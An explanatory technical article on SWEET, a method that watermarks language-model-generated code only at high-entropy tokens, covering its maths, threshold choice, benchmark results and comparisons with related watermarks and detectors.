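# SWEET: watermarking machine-generated code with an entropy threshold

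## Why is machine-written code hard to watermark?

SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding) hides a statistical mark in program code while a language model generates it, so that someone with the right key can later test whether the code came from that model. Taehyun Lee, Seokhee Hong and colleagues first described it in *Who Wrote this Code?* in May 2023 and presented the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok in August 2024. The two first authors, Lee and Hong, were at Seoul National University, as was Gunhee Kim, one of the corresponding authors. Hwaran Lee, Sangdoo Yun and Jamin Shin were at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER. The SNU-NAVER Hyperscale AI Center was among the funders.

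Lee and colleagues wanted to watermark code because models that write it competently also make it easier to plagiarise, to copy licensed code without permission and to produce malware. They cited a class action against Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI over the alleged unlawful use of source code, and people who shared machine-written malware on the dark web soon after ChatGPT's launch. A watermark might not help in such cases, since it works only on models whose operators switch it on. In 2023 researchers had built many detectors for prose but hardly any for code, and the watermarks that worked on prose did badly on programs.

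### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. A function called softmax turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

A sampler then draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

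Some steps leave much more room than others. Entropy measures how much:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.06.

Most tokens in code have low entropy. A programmer may name a variable almost anything, but every later use has to repeat the name, and brackets, colons and indentation follow from the grammar. Lee and colleagues measured a median entropy of 0.16 per token on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, against a mean of 0.50. So at half of the steps the model has at most about as much choice as when one token holds 96 per cent of the probability, and a minority of high-entropy steps raises the mean. Yu, Liu and Li (2026),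 in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, measured a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and found that names and literal values had consistently higher entropy than keywords, operators and delimiters.

### The green-list watermark

SWEET builds on the watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Lee and colleagues call this watermark WLLM. Before drawing each token, the software hashes the previous one (turns it into a number by a fixed rule) and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator makes a new split of the vocabulary each time, into a green list with a share γ of all tokens and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual.

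The lists look random, but anyone who has the hash rule and the generator can rebuild them from the finished text without running the model. Detection is then a matter of counting. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green tokens at a rate of about γ, while marked output has more of them. For a text of $T$ tokens, $G$ of them green, the z-score gives the excess in standard deviations:

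$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected without a watermark at γ = 0.25. That gives a z above 7, and the odds of such a count by chance are around 6 in 100 trillion. They suggested flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000.

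On news articles, with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the test detected 98.4 per cent of 200-token passages. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, and the test missed none of the three quarters of samples with the highest entropy. The missed passages tended to be text that the model had memorised or text that followed a template, such as a list of dates and times. Much code resembles such templated text.

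### Too weak or too strong

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^{\delta}$. If the green tokens together had probability $q$ before the boost, afterwards they have

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{\delta}}{1-q+q\,e^{\delta}}$$

Three cases show how this affects a program. The figures assume that the sampler draws from the resulting probabilities without sharpening them further.

| The step | Green before | Green at δ = 3 | Green at δ = 10 |
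|---|---|---|---|
| One red token has probability 0.99; all the rest is green | 1% | 17% | 99.6% |
| One red token has probability 0.8; a green rival has 0.2 | 20% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| Four equally likely tokens, one of them green | 25% | 87% | over 99.9% |

In the first case, the model still outputs the red token about 83 per cent of the time with a boost of 3, so the step adds little to the green count. A boost of 10 almost always forces a green token, and if the red one was the only correct continuation, the program may break. In the last case, the model outputs the green token 87 per cent of the time with a boost of 3, which does no harm if all four candidates are valid.

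Even the weaker boost can cause errors at near-certain steps. Suppose a function contains ten steps of the first kind, each with its one correct token on the red list. At δ = 3, the chance of getting all ten right is about 16 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent without a watermark. Such errors matter more in code than in prose because a single wrong token can stop a program from running.

Most of the damage probably happens in the middle row. Its entropy is 0.50, the HumanEval mean, and the boost makes a token with a one-in-five chance of being chosen the likely choice. Lee and colleagues give a real example from a HumanEval problem. After the word "return", the token with the highest logit was "sum", which also appears in the reference solution. The random split put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green one, the sampler drew "mean", and the function was wrong. *WaterMod* (Park,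 Park and colleagues, 2025) criticises the random split because it ignores which tokens fit the context and so often puts the suitable one on the red list.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues knew about the problem. Their paper opens with a caveat on low-entropy text, and one of its two examples is a line of code, `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`. Nearly everyone who starts that line will finish it the same way, person or machine, so there is little to tell them apart and no harmless way to change it. They also worked out how the green count depends on entropy, using a variant they call spike entropy:

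$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1+m\,p_k}, \qquad m = \frac{(1-\gamma)(e^{\delta}-1)}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}$$

If the average spike entropy over a text is at least $S^{\star}$, the expected number of green tokens is at least

$$\frac{\gamma e^{\delta}}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}\, T S^{\star}$$

For their news passages, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average $S$ was 0.807, which guarantees at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The observed average was 159.5. If every step had only one possible token, $S$ would drop to 0.568 and the guarantee would drop to 100, the number expected by chance, so the watermark would be undetectable even though it was still running.

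The limit also applies to anyone looking for a watermark from outside. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, restricts its probes to uncertain choices because a watermark cannot shift a nearly deterministic one.

### Short programs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues answered their own caveat by arguing that a low-entropy stretch matters little if the passage containing it has enough entropy overall. That is reasonable for a news article, but a lone function often has no higher-entropy text around it. Lee and colleagues found that the human-written solutions in their three main benchmarks average only 57 tokens, and the programs their model generated were about as short.

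For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. The news passages, with 159.5 green tokens out of 200, have a z of 8.4. At 57 tokens and the same share of green, z falls to 4.5, barely over the cut-off. Low entropy reduces z much further. Suppose a 57-token function has 40 forced tokens and 17 free ones, again with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The forced tokens are green half the time, which gives 20. If the candidates at the free steps divide evenly between the lists, 88 per cent of those draws are green, which gives 15 more. The total is 35 green tokens, against 28.5 expected by chance, so z is only 1.7.

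The 40 forced tokens in that sum carry no information about the watermark, but they count toward the length and add noise. SWEET addresses this by leaving low-entropy tokens unmarked and excluding them from the count.

*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that token-level entropy tends to understate the variety available across a whole output, and that a watermark can use this additional variety by selecting among complete candidate sequences. That seems right in principle, since two correct programs can differ throughout even when each is predictable line by line. However, the paper studies other kinds of constrained text, and it counts code generation among the tasks with still less variety.

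### Detectors that leave the program alone

Boosting logits can break programs. Post-hoc detectors leave the logits alone and judge the finished text without a watermark, so they don't reduce code quality. Some, such as GPTZero, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others need no training and use a language model's probabilities. DetectGPT, for instance, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies, as machine-written text tends to be.

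Lee and colleagues found that such tools performed close to guessing on code, and offered several explanations. The classifiers had probably seen little machine-written code in training. The programs were also well under the minimum length for OpenAI's 2023 classifier, which OpenAI withdrew after six months because of its low accuracy. DetectGPT has the further problem that code is hard to reword. When Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite one line at a time, the result was usually either identical to the original or broken. These explanations are conjectures more than tested causes, but the last is persuasive because the same lack of alternatives hampers WLLM.

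A distortion-free watermark puts its mark in the random draw that picks each token. If two tokens are equally likely, an ordinary sampler in effect tosses a coin, while a distortion-free sampler chooses using a number derived from a secret key. Averaged over all keys, each token still comes up half the time, so the programs should be as good as before. A detector with the key can check whether the text matches the choices that key would produce. Lee and colleagues compared SWEET with one such scheme, EXP-EDIT.

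This avoids the risk of boosting tokens too strongly, but it doesn't help when the text carries too little signal. When one token is nearly certain, almost every key produces that same token, so it gives the detector almost no evidence of a watermark. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies a scheme that preserves the token probabilities exactly, but its argument for detection still depends on some fraction of the tokens having enough entropy.

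### Measuring quality and detection

A watermark can fail by breaking code or by going undetected, so an evaluation has to report both kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues measured code quality with pass@1, the estimated share of generated programs that pass a problem's tests on the first attempt. If a model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for that problem is $c/n$, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Their main benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, consist of Python problems with test cases and human-written solutions. The human solutions also serve as the unmarked code that a detector should not flag.

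The true positive rate is the share of machine-written samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written samples that it wrongly flags. Lowering the z-score cut-off raises both, so catching more machine-written code also means flagging more human-written code. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine-written sample above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

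An AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs at the cut-off used in practice. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate with false positives held below 5 per cent, arguing that accusing a human author is worse than missing machine-written code. That limit is still loose, since it allows up to one in twenty human-written programs to be flagged. If human code matched chance exactly, a 5 per cent false positive rate would correspond to a z-score cut-off of about 1.64. The 57-token function above, with its z of 1.7, would be detected at that cut-off but would fall far short of the cut-off of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for news.

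## How does SWEET mark and detect code?

SWEET keeps WLLM's green-list rule but applies it, in both marking and detection, only at steps where the model's entropy exceeds a threshold τ.

### Marking

Lee and colleagues set out generation as a loop. For each new token:

1. The model reads the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. The software computes the Shannon entropy $H_t$ of those probabilities.
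3. If $H_t > \tau$, the software applies WLLM's rule: it draws a green list seeded by the previous token and adds δ to the green logits. Otherwise it leaves the logits alone.
4. The sampler draws the next token.

The threshold can range from 0 to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. At 0, SWEET is in effect WLLM, and at the maximum it marks nothing. In most experiments, Lee and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2.

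With an entropy threshold of τ = 0.6, SWEET doesn't alter an 80–20 choice between two tokens, whose entropy is 0.50, so the less likely token gets no boost even if it is green. When four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39, and SWEET boosts the green ones.

### Detection

The detector runs the prompt and the code through the model again to recompute the entropy at every position, because the finished text doesn't record which steps had high entropy. The generator measured entropy before adding δ, so the same model should compute the same values from the same text. A detector without the prompt or the original model has to approximate them.

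For each token whose entropy exceeds τ, the detector rebuilds the green list from the previous token and checks whether the token is on it. If it keeps $N^h$ tokens and $N^h_G$ of them are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{N^h_G - \gamma N^h}{\sqrt{N^h\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This is the WLLM formula computed over fewer tokens. A file may also contain code the model didn't write, such as the skeleton a teacher hands out with an assignment. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues gave such code to the model as context but left its tokens out of the count.

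Dropping tokens doesn't bias the test towards a positive result. Whether a token is counted depends on the text before it, not on the token itself, so in code written by someone who doesn't know the lists, the fraction of counted tokens that are green should still be about γ.

The previous token alone determines the green list, so a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that human text could look marked if it repeats a green pair many times, and they suggested counting each pair only once. SWEET's published detection procedure does not do this, but its entropy threshold probably excludes many repeats, because the second token of a familiar pair tends to be predictable.

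### A worked example

Suppose a program has 60 tokens and γ is 0.25. Twenty tokens have entropy above τ, and 14 of those are green. Of the 40 below τ, 10 are green, the number expected by chance.

| Tokens counted | Green | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 24 | 15 | 2.7 |
| The 20 above τ | 14 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 5 above a much higher τ | 4 | 1.25 | 2.8 |

The first two rows both have a surplus of nine green tokens. The 40 low-entropy tokens don't change this surplus, but they raise the standard deviation from 1.9 to 3.4. Leaving them out raises the score above the cut-off of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested.

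With a much higher threshold, only five tokens remain. 80 per cent of them are green, the largest share in the table, but five tokens are too few to rule out chance. Even if all five were green, z would be only 3.9.

When Lee and colleagues increased τ in experiments on HumanEval and MBPP, AUROC likewise rose to a peak and then fell. The share of correct programs moved towards that of the unmarked model, because SWEET applied the watermark at fewer steps.

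### Theorem 1

Lee and colleagues also derived a condition under which dropping tokens should help. They started from the spike-entropy bound of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which guarantees an expected $\alpha\gamma N\overline{S}$ green tokens in a text of $N$ tokens. Here $\overline{S}$ is the mean spike entropy of the text and $\alpha = e^{\delta}/(1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma)$. Putting that count into the formula for z gives a floor under WLLM's expected score:

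$$z \ge \frac{\gamma\sqrt{N}\,(\alpha\overline{S}-1)}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

SWEET has a floor of the same form, with $N^h$ in place of $N$ and $\overline{S^h}$, the mean over the tokens above the threshold, in place of $\overline{S}$. Its floor is at least as high as WLLM's when the share of tokens it keeps, $N^h/N$, satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^h}{N}} \ge \frac{\alpha\overline{S}-1}{\alpha\overline{S^h}-1}$$

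SWEET can discard a large share of the text without weakening detection if the tokens it keeps have much higher spike entropy than average.

With γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, α is 3.48. Suppose the mean spike entropy is 0.4 across all tokens and 0.7 across those above the threshold. The condition then holds as long as SWEET drops no more than about 92 per cent of the tokens. If SWEET drops 48 tokens from a 60-token program, the floor is 1.8 for WLLM and 2.9 for SWEET.

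The condition is easy to meet. Spike entropy has a minimum of $1/\alpha$, here 0.287, when only one token is possible. If every dropped token were at that minimum, the condition would hold no matter what share of tokens SWEET dropped. In the example, it fails only if the dropped tokens' average spike entropy is above about 0.376, which is nearly the average for the whole text.

However, a higher floor doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the actual value can be well above the floor, as it was for the news passages of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. WLLM could therefore still score higher on a given program even when the theorem's condition holds. The theorem also doesn't cover the scores of human-written code, which affect AUROC too.

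The proof selects tokens by spike entropy, but the algorithm selects them by Shannon entropy, and the two measures can rank steps differently. For example, an even choice between two tokens has lower Shannon entropy (0.69 against 1.11) but higher spike entropy (0.45 against 0.42) than a step where one token has probability 0.85 and a hundred others share the rest equally. At τ = 0.9, SWEET would skip the even choice and mark the other step, even though the even choice has a higher guaranteed minimum chance of producing a green token.

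### Choosing the threshold

Testing every threshold by generating and running programs is expensive, so Lee and colleagues worked out a way to estimate a good one from existing code. For a text of fixed length $N$, the definition of z implies

$$z \propto \sqrt{\frac{N^h}{N}}\left(\frac{N^h_G}{N^h}-\gamma\right)$$

Raising τ shrinks the first factor, because fewer tokens remain, and generally increases the second, because a larger share of those tokens is green. The best threshold maximizes the product of the two factors.

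To find the best threshold τ, the researchers ran the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code, through StarCoder, the open code model used in their main experiments. At each position they recorded the entropy and the probability of drawing a green token after the boost, averaged over 500 random splits of the vocabulary. A single pass through the corpus let them estimate both factors for any τ. The estimate peaked at thresholds between 0.820 and 0.871, while the best thresholds in the experiments were roughly 0.3 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 leaves out an even choice between two tokens and includes an even choice among three, whose entropy is 1.10.

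The formula that Lee and colleagues print for this estimate, their Equation 8, drops the square root:

$$z' = E\left[\frac{N^h}{N}\right]\left(E\left[\frac{N^h_G}{N^h}\right]-\gamma\right)$$

Without the root, the product is the expected surplus of green tokens per token of text. In the worked example, that surplus is 9 in 60 whether the detector counts 60 tokens or 20, so $z'$ is 0.15 both times, while the real z rises from 2.7 to 4.6. Averaged over the random splits, a boosted step produces a green token with probability at least γ, so raising τ cannot increase the surplus. The printed formula would therefore be highest at τ = 0 and could not peak near 0.85. Most likely, the calculation included the root and the printed formula omits it by mistake.

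The estimate is specific to StarCoder and Python. StarCoder-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, has much lower entropies. For that model, Lee and colleagues searched thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2. An operator who changes models would need to calibrate again.

*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) gives each token a weight in the detector that grows with its entropy, instead of using a cut-off. A token just under τ then counts for nearly as much as one just over it, which seems more sensible than ignoring one and fully counting the other. However, SWEET also uses its threshold to protect the program from damage during generation, which a change to the detector can't do.

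### Which tokens SWEET marks

Lee and colleagues used Python's tokenizer to sort the marked tokens in their HumanEval programs by type. They counted built-in functions and familiar methods like `append` separately, so the tokens classed as names are mostly identifiers such as variable names. As they raised the entropy threshold τ, the share of names among marked tokens rose from 26 to 63 per cent. The share of reserved words, such as `if` and `return`, rose from 12 to 20 per cent, and that of indentation fell towards zero.

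Names are a good place for a watermark because many different names work equally well, but a watermark that relies mainly on them is vulnerable to variable renaming. Reserved words are riskier to mark because the model can be unsure which keyword to use even when only one is correct. Lee and colleagues took the growing share of reserved words to mean that the model had several ways to organise the program's logic, which may also be true.

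Kim, Park and Han (2026) make this objection in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*. They found that keywords and other tokens critical to syntax often have the highest entropy. If so, a threshold directs the boost towards some of the tokens that most need protection. The measurements in the paper's earlier 2025 version come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that names had higher entropy than keywords in the 3B model of the same family.

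The two findings may be compatible, since keywords differ a great deal. A keyword that opens a new statement is often a real choice, whereas the `in` of a `for` loop is nearly automatic, so an average over all keywords depends on how often each one appears. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and SWEET treats this as a sign of how many continuations would work. But a model that gives `<` and `<=` similar probabilities at the edge of a range has high entropy, even though perhaps only one of them is correct.

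### Undetectable marks at low entropy

Even where the boost does no harm, it changes how often the model picks each token, so someone without the key might notice the bias after collecting enough output. Cryptographers have pursued a stricter goal called undetectability, which means that no efficient test can tell marked from unmarked output without the key, however many samples the tester requests. They also want the watermark to be robust, meaning it survives editing.

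Earlier schemes achieved both only when many tokens had high entropy, proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. An older scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir works at very low entropy, but its detector needs a long stretch of unchanged text. In April 2026, *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, by Noam Mazor, Andrew Morgan and Rafael Pass, reduced the requirement for a robust mark. In a long enough stretch of output, a constant fraction of the tokens must each have at least one bit of empirical entropy, which means the model gave the chosen token a probability of one half or less. The remaining tokens can have none.

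The scheme relies on a pseudorandom code, which produces strings of bits that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The key holder can recognise them even after many bits have flipped. A secret hash function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. To write a token, the software draws two candidates from the model's unaltered probabilities. If their bits differ, it outputs the candidate that matches the next bit of the code. Otherwise, it outputs either one at random. Because the code bits look like coin tosses, the result looks like an ordinary draw. The detector hashes the tokens back into bits and tries to decode them.

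For a token with one bit of empirical entropy, the analysis gives at least a 1/4 chance that the two candidates have different bits, and then the output matches the code. Otherwise the output matches by chance half the time, so the total probability of a match is at least 5/8. A token with no entropy matches half the time. If a fraction $f$ of the tokens have enough entropy, the error rate is therefore about $1/2 - f/8$.

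*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), a study of distortion-free watermarks, found that popular open models put more than half the probability on a single token at about 90 per cent of steps. Every token drawn at the other steps qualifies, which suggests that $f$ is at least 0.1 in practice. At $f = 0.1$ the guaranteed rate of matching bits is 51.25 per cent, and even a detector given the code string would need to count matches over about 25,600 tokens to reach a z of 4. Real output may do better than the guarantee, but a 57-token function would still be far too short. SWEET needs much less text because it gives up undetectability and can shift the probabilities much further.

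The mark survives random replacement of nearly half of the tokens. This result relies on a strong form of a standard cryptographic assumption, that learning parity with noise (recovering a hidden rule from slightly corrupted sums of bits) is hard.

Deletions are harder to handle. To stay aligned with the text after a deletion, the detector needs the same hash function for a whole block, so the errors are no longer independent. For example, if the model keeps choosing between the same two tokens, the hash function either gives them different values every time or never does. Mazor, Morgan and Pass prove that the mark survives random deletions if its errors behave like independent coin flips, but they consider this assumption unrealistic for ordinary language. It seems no more realistic for code, where the model's free choices cluster around names and it has almost none in long runs of syntax.

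They also have a version without that assumption, which uses a code from *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) and withstands insertions and deletions chosen by an adversary. This version depends on a newer and less established hardness conjecture, and the share of edits it tolerates is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of tokens with enough entropy. If one token in ten had enough entropy, it would tolerate on the order of one edit per 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It is still an open question whether, without such assumptions about the errors, an undetectable mark on low-entropy text can survive the loss of a substantial share of its tokens.

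## How well does SWEET work, and what does it cost?

Lee and colleagues ran their main experiment on StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model from May 2023. It generated 40 programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval and the 1,000 data-science problems in DS-1000, and 20 for each of the 500 problems in MBPP. The researchers tested 15 versions of WLLM, combining three values of γ (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5) with five values of δ between 0.5 and 4. They tested 60 versions of SWEET, because they also tried four entropy thresholds with each combination.

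### Results on StarCoder

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but breaks more programs, so Lee and colleagues set a target for either pass@1 or AUROC and compared results on the other. The table shows the setting with the best pass@1 among those with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The last two columns give the true positive rate when the false positive rate is below 5 per cent.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, unmarked | Pass@1, WLLM | Pass@1, SWEET | Caught, WLLM | Caught, SWEET |
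|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 65.2% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8 | 24.2 | 33.2 | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 | 79.3% | 64.9% |

SWEET preserved more working code than WLLM on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, SWEET lowered pass@1 by 2.4 per cent in relative terms, while WLLM lowered it by 24 per cent. Both methods did worse on DS-1000, where WLLM lost two thirds of its correct programs and SWEET lost more than a quarter.

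WLLM detected more machine-generated programs than SWEET on MBPP and DS-1000, but at settings that broke far more code. In a fairer comparison, where both methods lost about 10 per cent of pass@1, SWEET detected 59.0 per cent of the programs on MBPP, compared with 17.8 per cent for WLLM. On DS-1000, SWEET still detected only 38.4 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for WLLM.

Lee and colleagues write that no post-hoc detector had an AUROC above 0.6 on these benchmarks, although their table lists DetectGPT at 0.606 on DS-1000. The distortion-free watermark EXP-EDIT did no better, with AUROCs between 0.489 and 0.546. StarCoder was running at a temperature of 0.2, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and leaves such a watermark little randomness to use. At a temperature of 1, EXP-EDIT's AUROC was about 0.74, but its pass@1 on HumanEval was only 19.3. The unmarked model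 scored 18.3 at that temperature, so the higher temperature lowered pass@1, not the watermark.

### Is the extra setting an unfair advantage?

SWEET has one more setting to tune than WLLM, and Lee and colleagues picked the best settings on the same problems they used for the final scores. They had four times as many versions of SWEET to choose from as of WLLM, so SWEET could have come out ahead partly by luck.

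They answered this by fixing the threshold. For each of the four values, they plotted the best combinations of pass@1 and AUROC that SWEET and WLLM could reach by varying γ and δ. SWEET was ahead at every threshold on all three benchmarks. With the threshold fixed, both methods have the same 15 settings, so SWEET's lead can't come from having more settings to choose from.

A poor threshold still lowers pass@1. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged SWEET's HumanEval results over its thresholds in *Invisible Entropy* and got a pass@1 of 30.1 with an AUROC of 0.944. The best setting in the table above has nearly the same AUROC, 0.943, but a higher pass@1 of 32.6.

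### Other languages, models and lengths

In C++, SWEET had a pass@1 of 29.0, compared with 29.4 without a watermark, and an AUROC of 0.904. In the same comparison, WLLM had a pass@1 of 25.9 and an AUROC of 0.887, below the 0.9 target. The Java results were less favourable to SWEET. With about a 10 per cent loss of quality allowed, it detected 45.7 per cent of programs and WLLM detected 51.8 per cent, although SWEET had the higher AUROC and more of its code worked.

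The pattern was similar on LLaMA2-13B, a general-purpose model from 2023. At an AUROC of at least 0.9, SWEET had a pass@1 of 15.5 on HumanEval, against 9.2 for WLLM and 17.3 without a watermark. WLLM again detected more programs, 72.0 per cent against 61.6 for SWEET.

SWEET's detection works much better on longer code. When Lee and colleagues scored only the first tokens of each program, AUROC reached 1.0 on HumanEval and MBPP once the samples exceeded 70 tokens. They required only 20 programs of each kind to calculate a score, so a score of 1.0 doesn't establish that errors are rare.

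Longer programs also help SWEET's competitors. ClassEval tasks require whole Python classes, and the solutions average 352 tokens. GPTZero was close to guessing on HumanEval, but on ClassEval it had an AUROC of 0.885 and caught 80 per cent of the machine-written classes. SWEET still did clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.980 and 92 per cent caught, but much of its advantage over post-hoc detectors on the main benchmarks may come from the programs being short.

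The ClassEval results are too noisy to show which watermark best preserves code quality. The benchmark has 100 problems, and Lee and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. StarCoder-Instruct solved 14 without a watermark, 13 with SWEET and 12 with WLLM. It solved 21 with EXP-EDIT, even though EXP-EDIT leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged. If chance can add seven solved problems, then losing one or two is weak evidence that SWEET or WLLM reduces quality.

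### Detection without the prompt or the original model

Someone checking an unknown file rarely has the prompt that SWEET's detector needs. Lee and colleagues therefore tested each HumanEval program five times, each time with a different generic opening, such as `def solution(*args):`, placed before it, and averaged the five z-scores. AUROC fell, but SWEET still scored higher than WLLM at every threshold. They plotted the drop but didn't give a number for it.

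With the wrong prompt, the detector counts some tokens that SWEET didn't mark and skips some that it did. This weakens the evidence in marked code but shouldn't make human code look marked, because the detector still decides whether to count each token using only the text before it.

A smaller model can also stand in for the original when checking for the watermark. Lee and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to check programs written by LLaMA2-13B and called the loss in detection performance insignificant, though they again gave only a plot. They suggest the substitute worked well because both models were trained on the same data, so a substitute trained on different data may do worse.

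Gu and colleagues tried smaller substitutes, versions of StarCoder with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. They used WLLM to mark the HumanEval programs and SWEET only to detect them:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at under 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WLLM, counting every token | 0.904 | 65.2% |
| SWEET with the 3B model | 0.933 | 72.2% |
| SWEET with the 1B model | 0.925 | 61.5% |

So even a rough estimate of entropy improved AUROC, although using the smallest model detected fewer programs than WLLM at the 5 per cent limit. Gu and colleagues also list a lower pass@1 for SWEET with these substitutes, 25.3 instead of 30.1. That drop comes from using WLLM to mark the programs, since using a different model at detection can't change code that already exists.

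### Computing cost

Adding the watermark takes little extra computation, because the model computes the next-token probabilities anyway. Yu and colleagues timed Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on one consumer graphics card. The model took 18.09 milliseconds per token without a watermark, 18.91 with WLLM and 18.97 with SWEET, a slowdown of about 5 per cent with either watermark.

SWEET needs more computation than WLLM at detection, because it runs the language model once and WLLM doesn't run it at all. DetectGPT needs about 100 runs with the 100 altered copies Lee and colleagues used. EXP-EDIT needs no model, but it compares the text with a long key sequence and repeats the calculation 500 times.

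On the HumanEval benchmark, Gu and colleagues measured a total detection time of 111 seconds for SWEET and 56 for WLLM. Doubling the time is tolerable for occasional checks. A bigger obstacle is that detection with SWEET requires the model itself, so a company that keeps its model private would have to run every check or trust someone else with a copy.

### Methods that change how entropy is used

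Several teams have since tested their own methods against SWEET and other baselines, and the new method usually performed best. Their comparisons between two older methods are more informative, because the testers had less reason to favor either one.

EWD, the entropy-weighted detector from *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, works on text watermarked by WLLM. Gu and colleagues compared it with SWEET on StarCoder. On HumanEval, the two performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.943 for EWD and 0.944 for SWEET, and pass@1 scores of 29.5 and 30.1. On MBPP, EWD detected 67.8 per cent of programs and SWEET detected 53.6 per cent, but pass@1 was 29.3 with EWD and 32.2 with SWEET.

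Gu and colleagues propose a method, Invisible Entropy, that avoids running the original model at detection. A small text-embedding model summarises the code so far, and a classifier predicts whether the next token's entropy will exceed a threshold. Together they have 130 million parameters, less than 1 per cent of StarCoder's size. The classifier, trained on MBPP's training problems, was right about 81 to 87 per cent of the time on MBPP's test problems, depending on the threshold, and 67 to 76 per cent on HumanEval.

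Despite those errors, Invisible Entropy came close to SWEET. On HumanEval it had an AUROC of 0.941 and a pass@1 of 29.4. On MBPP it had 0.892 and 30.1, compared with SWEET's 0.901 and 32.2. It took 100 seconds where SWEET took 111, a smaller saving than its size would lead one to expect. Its main benefit is that the model's owner can share a detector without sharing the model.

Invisible Entropy also picks a threshold for each program by comparing green counts at successive thresholds. Gu and colleagues argue that this leaves the false positive rate unchanged, since z has the same distribution in human text at any threshold. That is true for a threshold chosen in advance, but not necessarily for one chosen after looking at the green tokens in the text being tested.

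### Grammar-based watermarks

Yu and colleagues published GDW, short for Grammar-Driven Watermark, in July 2026. A parser works out which tokens the language's grammar allows next, and GDW boosts only the green tokens among them. Names and literal values get twice the boost of keywords, operators and punctuation. At detection they also get twice the weight:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,(g_t-\gamma)}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_t r_t^2}}$$

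Here $g_t$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and $r_t$ is 2 for names and literals and 1 for everything else. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the language model. The parser makes generation about 14 per cent slower than it is without a watermark.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods by varying the strength of each watermark and recording pass@1 and F1. F1 combines the share of marked programs a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They set the false positive rate at 1 per cent and averaged F1 over the range of pass@1 that all the methods covered. The table gives the averages for HumanEval. StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder date from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025. Sampling draws each token at random, as in the earlier experiments, while beam search keeps the five highest-scoring partial programs at every step.

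| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, sampling | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, beam | Qwen3-4B, sampling | Qwen3-4B, beam | StarCoder2-3B, sampling | StarCoder2-3B, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WLLM | 0.745 | 0.832 | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.691 | 0.848 |
| SWEET | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.743 |
| EWD | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.712 | 0.795 |
| STONE | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.666 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.686 |
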